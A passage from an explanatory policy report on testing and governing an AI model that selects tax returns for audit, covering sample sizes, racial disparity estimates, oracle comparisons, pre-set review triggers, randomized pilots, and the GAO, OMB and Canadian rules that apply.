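| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 3.7 to 12.3 points |
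| 5,000 | 1.0 point | 6.1 to 9.9 points |

With 200 selections under each objective, the agency can't tell whether the new one reduces the Black share of audits, but with 5,000 it can be confident that it does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the agency would need about 580 selections under each objective if the difference is 8 points, and about 2,400 if it is 4 points.

The formula assumes that the two lists contain different people. If they overlap, the error is smaller. The formula also assumes that every return counts equally, but research audits usually represent different numbers of taxpayers, which tends to make the error larger.

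Estimating race from names and addresses adds more uncertainty. Suppose the average estimated probability of being Black is 0.7 for the Black taxpayers that either model selects and 0.1 for the others. The average probability would be 0.43 × 0.7 + 0.57 × 0.1, or 35.8%, on the first list and 31.0% on the second. The 8-point difference between the lists would appear as only 4.8 points.

The agency could correct this by dividing by 0.6, the difference between 0.7 and 0.1. But dividing also magnifies random variation, so the corrected figure has a larger standard error than one based on known race. The 0.6 is also an estimate, and it may differ between the two lists. An agency that reports only the simple standard error will therefore overstate the precision of its result.

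### Step 3: Compare each model with its oracle

Next, the agency ranks the same random audits by their true errors and compares the resulting racial gap with the gap each model produces.

| Objective | Gap with the oracle | Gap with the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit overclaims | 1.00 point | 1.44 points | 0.44 points |
| All unpaid tax, same share of business returns | 0.25 points | 0.94 points | 0.69 points |

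The new objective removes about a third of the gap when the agency compares the two models, but three-quarters when it compares the oracles, which predict perfectly. Most of the 0.94 points that remain with the models come from imperfect prediction, so the agency should look for missing records and unreliable features before it considers changing the objective again. The share due to prediction is approximate, because an inaccurate model also misses some of the real differences between the groups.

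If an agency skips this step, it may blame the objective for a problem in its data, or the reverse. It can make the same mistake if it builds the oracle from ordinary audits, because an audit that closes by default doesn't establish the true error.

### Step 4: Set goals and triggers before launch

Before it audits anyone with the new model, the agency writes down which results it expects, which it would accept and which would force it to reconsider.

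| Measure | Forecast | Goal | Trigger for a review, if it lasts two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in audit rates | 0.94 points | At most 1.0 point | Above 1.2 points |
| Unpaid tax found per audit | $5,800 | At least $5,000 | Below $4,500 |
| Completed audits that find nothing | 20% | At most 25% | Above 30% |
| Audits closed without a reply | No forecast | At most 30% | Above 35% |

The agency can't forecast the last measure from research audits because people rarely fail to respond to them. It still needs to set a limit for that measure. Otherwise, the new model could meet the other three goals while more people lose credits because they didn't respond.

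Triggers also need protection against false alarms. Four measures checked every quarter make 16 checks a year. If each check has a 5% chance of crossing its limit through bad luck, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Requiring the same measure to cross its limit two quarters in a row reduces this to about 3%. But a real problem will then continue for at least six months before the review starts, so the agency might want a separate rule for very large changes.

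GAO advises agencies to express performance goals as measurable objectives or quantitative standards. Agencies often promise instead to "monitor fairness" and decide what counts as fair after seeing the results. An overseer can check that the goals are dated before the first audit and that someone has the authority to pause the model when it crosses a limit.

### Step 5: Run both models on randomly assigned returns

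The back-test can't show how people will respond to real letters or how much of the tax the agency will collect. The agency therefore randomly splits its 1 million returns in half. The current model selects 5,000 returns from one half, and the new model selects 5,000 from the other.

Everything except the model should stay the same. The agency sends the same letters at the same point in the refund process and assigns cases to examiners at random, without telling them which model picked each return. Otherwise, the agency might credit the new model with results that came from better examiners.

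Amounts of money vary so much between returns that they also need large samples. In the back-test, the new model found an average of $5,800 per audit and the current one found $5,000. If individual results have a standard deviation of $15,000, the standard error of that $800 difference is:

$15,000 × √(2/5,000) = $300

With 200 audits from each model, it would be $1,500, nearly twice the difference the agency wants to detect. The agency needs even more audits to measure results for one group. If 43% of 200 audits are of Black taxpayers, the agency has only 86 cases from which to estimate how often they don't reply.

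The agency can compare the racial makeup of the selections without auditing anyone, by running both models on all 1 million returns and comparing the two lists of 10,000. This is especially useful when the models pick different people, as at the IRS, where GAO reports that the new DDb scoring model identified largely different returns from the existing one. The agency needs audits only to measure outcomes such as replies, errors and money collected.

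### Step 6: Monitor, publish and say who may change the objective

After launch, the agency compares its results with the goals each quarter and repeats the back-test each year on new random audits, because taxpayers' behavior, tax laws and outside records change. In May 2025, TIGTA recommended that the IRS use audit results in monitoring and continuously refining its AI selection models. The recommendation was still open in January 2026.

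The invented agency publishes its purpose, its label in plain words, the table from step 2 and the yearly results. It shows the model's features and their weights to inspectors but not to the public. Under GAO's framework, outside assessors should get test results, change logs, explanations of important design choices and a copy of the model or its code.

A public list of AI systems helps only if it is complete. GAO (2026) published details of 57 IRS uses of AI as of June 2025. But GAO separately found that the IRS's own inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said contractors were providing to help build criminal cases.

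The agency must also decide who can change the model and its objective. Its analysts may retrain the model on new data, but only the commissioner may change the label, the threshold or the constraint, and the commissioner must publish the reason for each change. Without this rule, the objective can change through small adjustments that nobody regards as policy decisions.

The IRS has had trouble keeping track of a simpler kind of plan. TIGTA found that the agency-wide plan and the refundable credits division's own monitoring report had different numbers of planned audits for fiscal year 2024 for some types of audit. The IRS revised the agency-wide plan but never reissued it or finalized any version. It agreed to start logging all such changes.

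The AI policy that the IRS (2026) issued in February requires an accountable official to approve each use of AI before it affects the agency's operations, and the inventory must record that person's name and the date. The official is generally an executive or manager, and leaders of the business unit may decide who is accountable for the results. The record identifies someone to question about a model. But if the unit that wants the model also picks the person who approves it, someone outside the unit should have to agree to a change of objective.

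### What official rules require

Federal guidance covers parts of this procedure. GAO's framework sets out good practice for agencies and the people who inspect them, but it isn't binding. The binding rules come from the White House budget office, whose director ordered agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI (Vought, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*). Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls such orders "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into structures and procedures that agencies can act on.

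| Step | GAO framework | Vought memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and label | Clear goals and written technical specifications | An impact assessment that states the purpose and expected benefit |
| 2. Back-test | Assessment against defined measures, including for bias | Testing before launch and a comparison with the existing process |
| 3. Oracle | Checks of data reliability and the choice of variables | A summary of the data's quality and fitness for the purpose |
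| 4. Goals and triggers | A range of acceptable change in the data and model | A plan to stop using AI that performs below "an appropriate level" |
| 5. Side-by-side test | Conditions for expanding the system's use | Pilots of limited scale and duration |
| 6. Monitoring and control | Defined roles, monitoring and records of corrections | Monitoring, independent review and a signature accepting the risk |

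The memorandum comes closest to addressing the choice of objective when it requires agencies to update impact assessments "using target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". An agency that treats nonresponse as proof of an error would struggle to meet that standard. But agencies only have to compare a new system with their existing process, not with other objectives. They also don't have to use an oracle, assign cases at random or set a numerical limit for differences between groups. An agency could complete the required paperwork without learning that another objective would select very different people.

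An agency that changes a model's objective should at least reassess the model. Agencies must reassess a system after a significant modification, which includes a significant change to its intended purpose. Switching from credit overclaims to all unpaid tax would probably count as significant, but raising an error threshold from $200 to $500 might not, even though it can change who gets audited.

The safeguards may not apply to tax audits. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to critical government services. The memorandum's list of uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact includes detecting fraud in government services and deciding whether people remain eligible for benefits, but not tax audits. A model that leads the IRS to withhold a family's refundable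 credit seems to fit the general definition, but under the IRS policy the accountable official decides whether it does.

The memorandum also excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, and it covers only the parts of a larger system that rely on AI. The IRS might therefore have to test the DDb's scoring model but not the rules that decide which returns it scores. GAO, by contrast, treats the whole DDb as an early form of AI.

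Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document the safeguards for their high-impact systems, and must stop using any AI that doesn't comply. They can get waivers, and can exempt pilots if their chief AI officer approves. People affected by an exempt pilot should be able to opt out "when possible", but an audit pilot probably couldn't allow that.

The memorandum was still on the White House list in July 2026, and none of the memoranda issued by late June had replaced it. In September, Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that an inspector general had told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better. GAO still presented its 2021 framework on its website in February 2026.

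Canada has stronger disclosure requirements than the American memorandum, which requires agencies to write impact assessments but not to publish them. Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, federal departments must complete an impact assessment before launching a system and must publish the results. They must also test the data for unintended bias and publish information on how well the system meets its program's goals.
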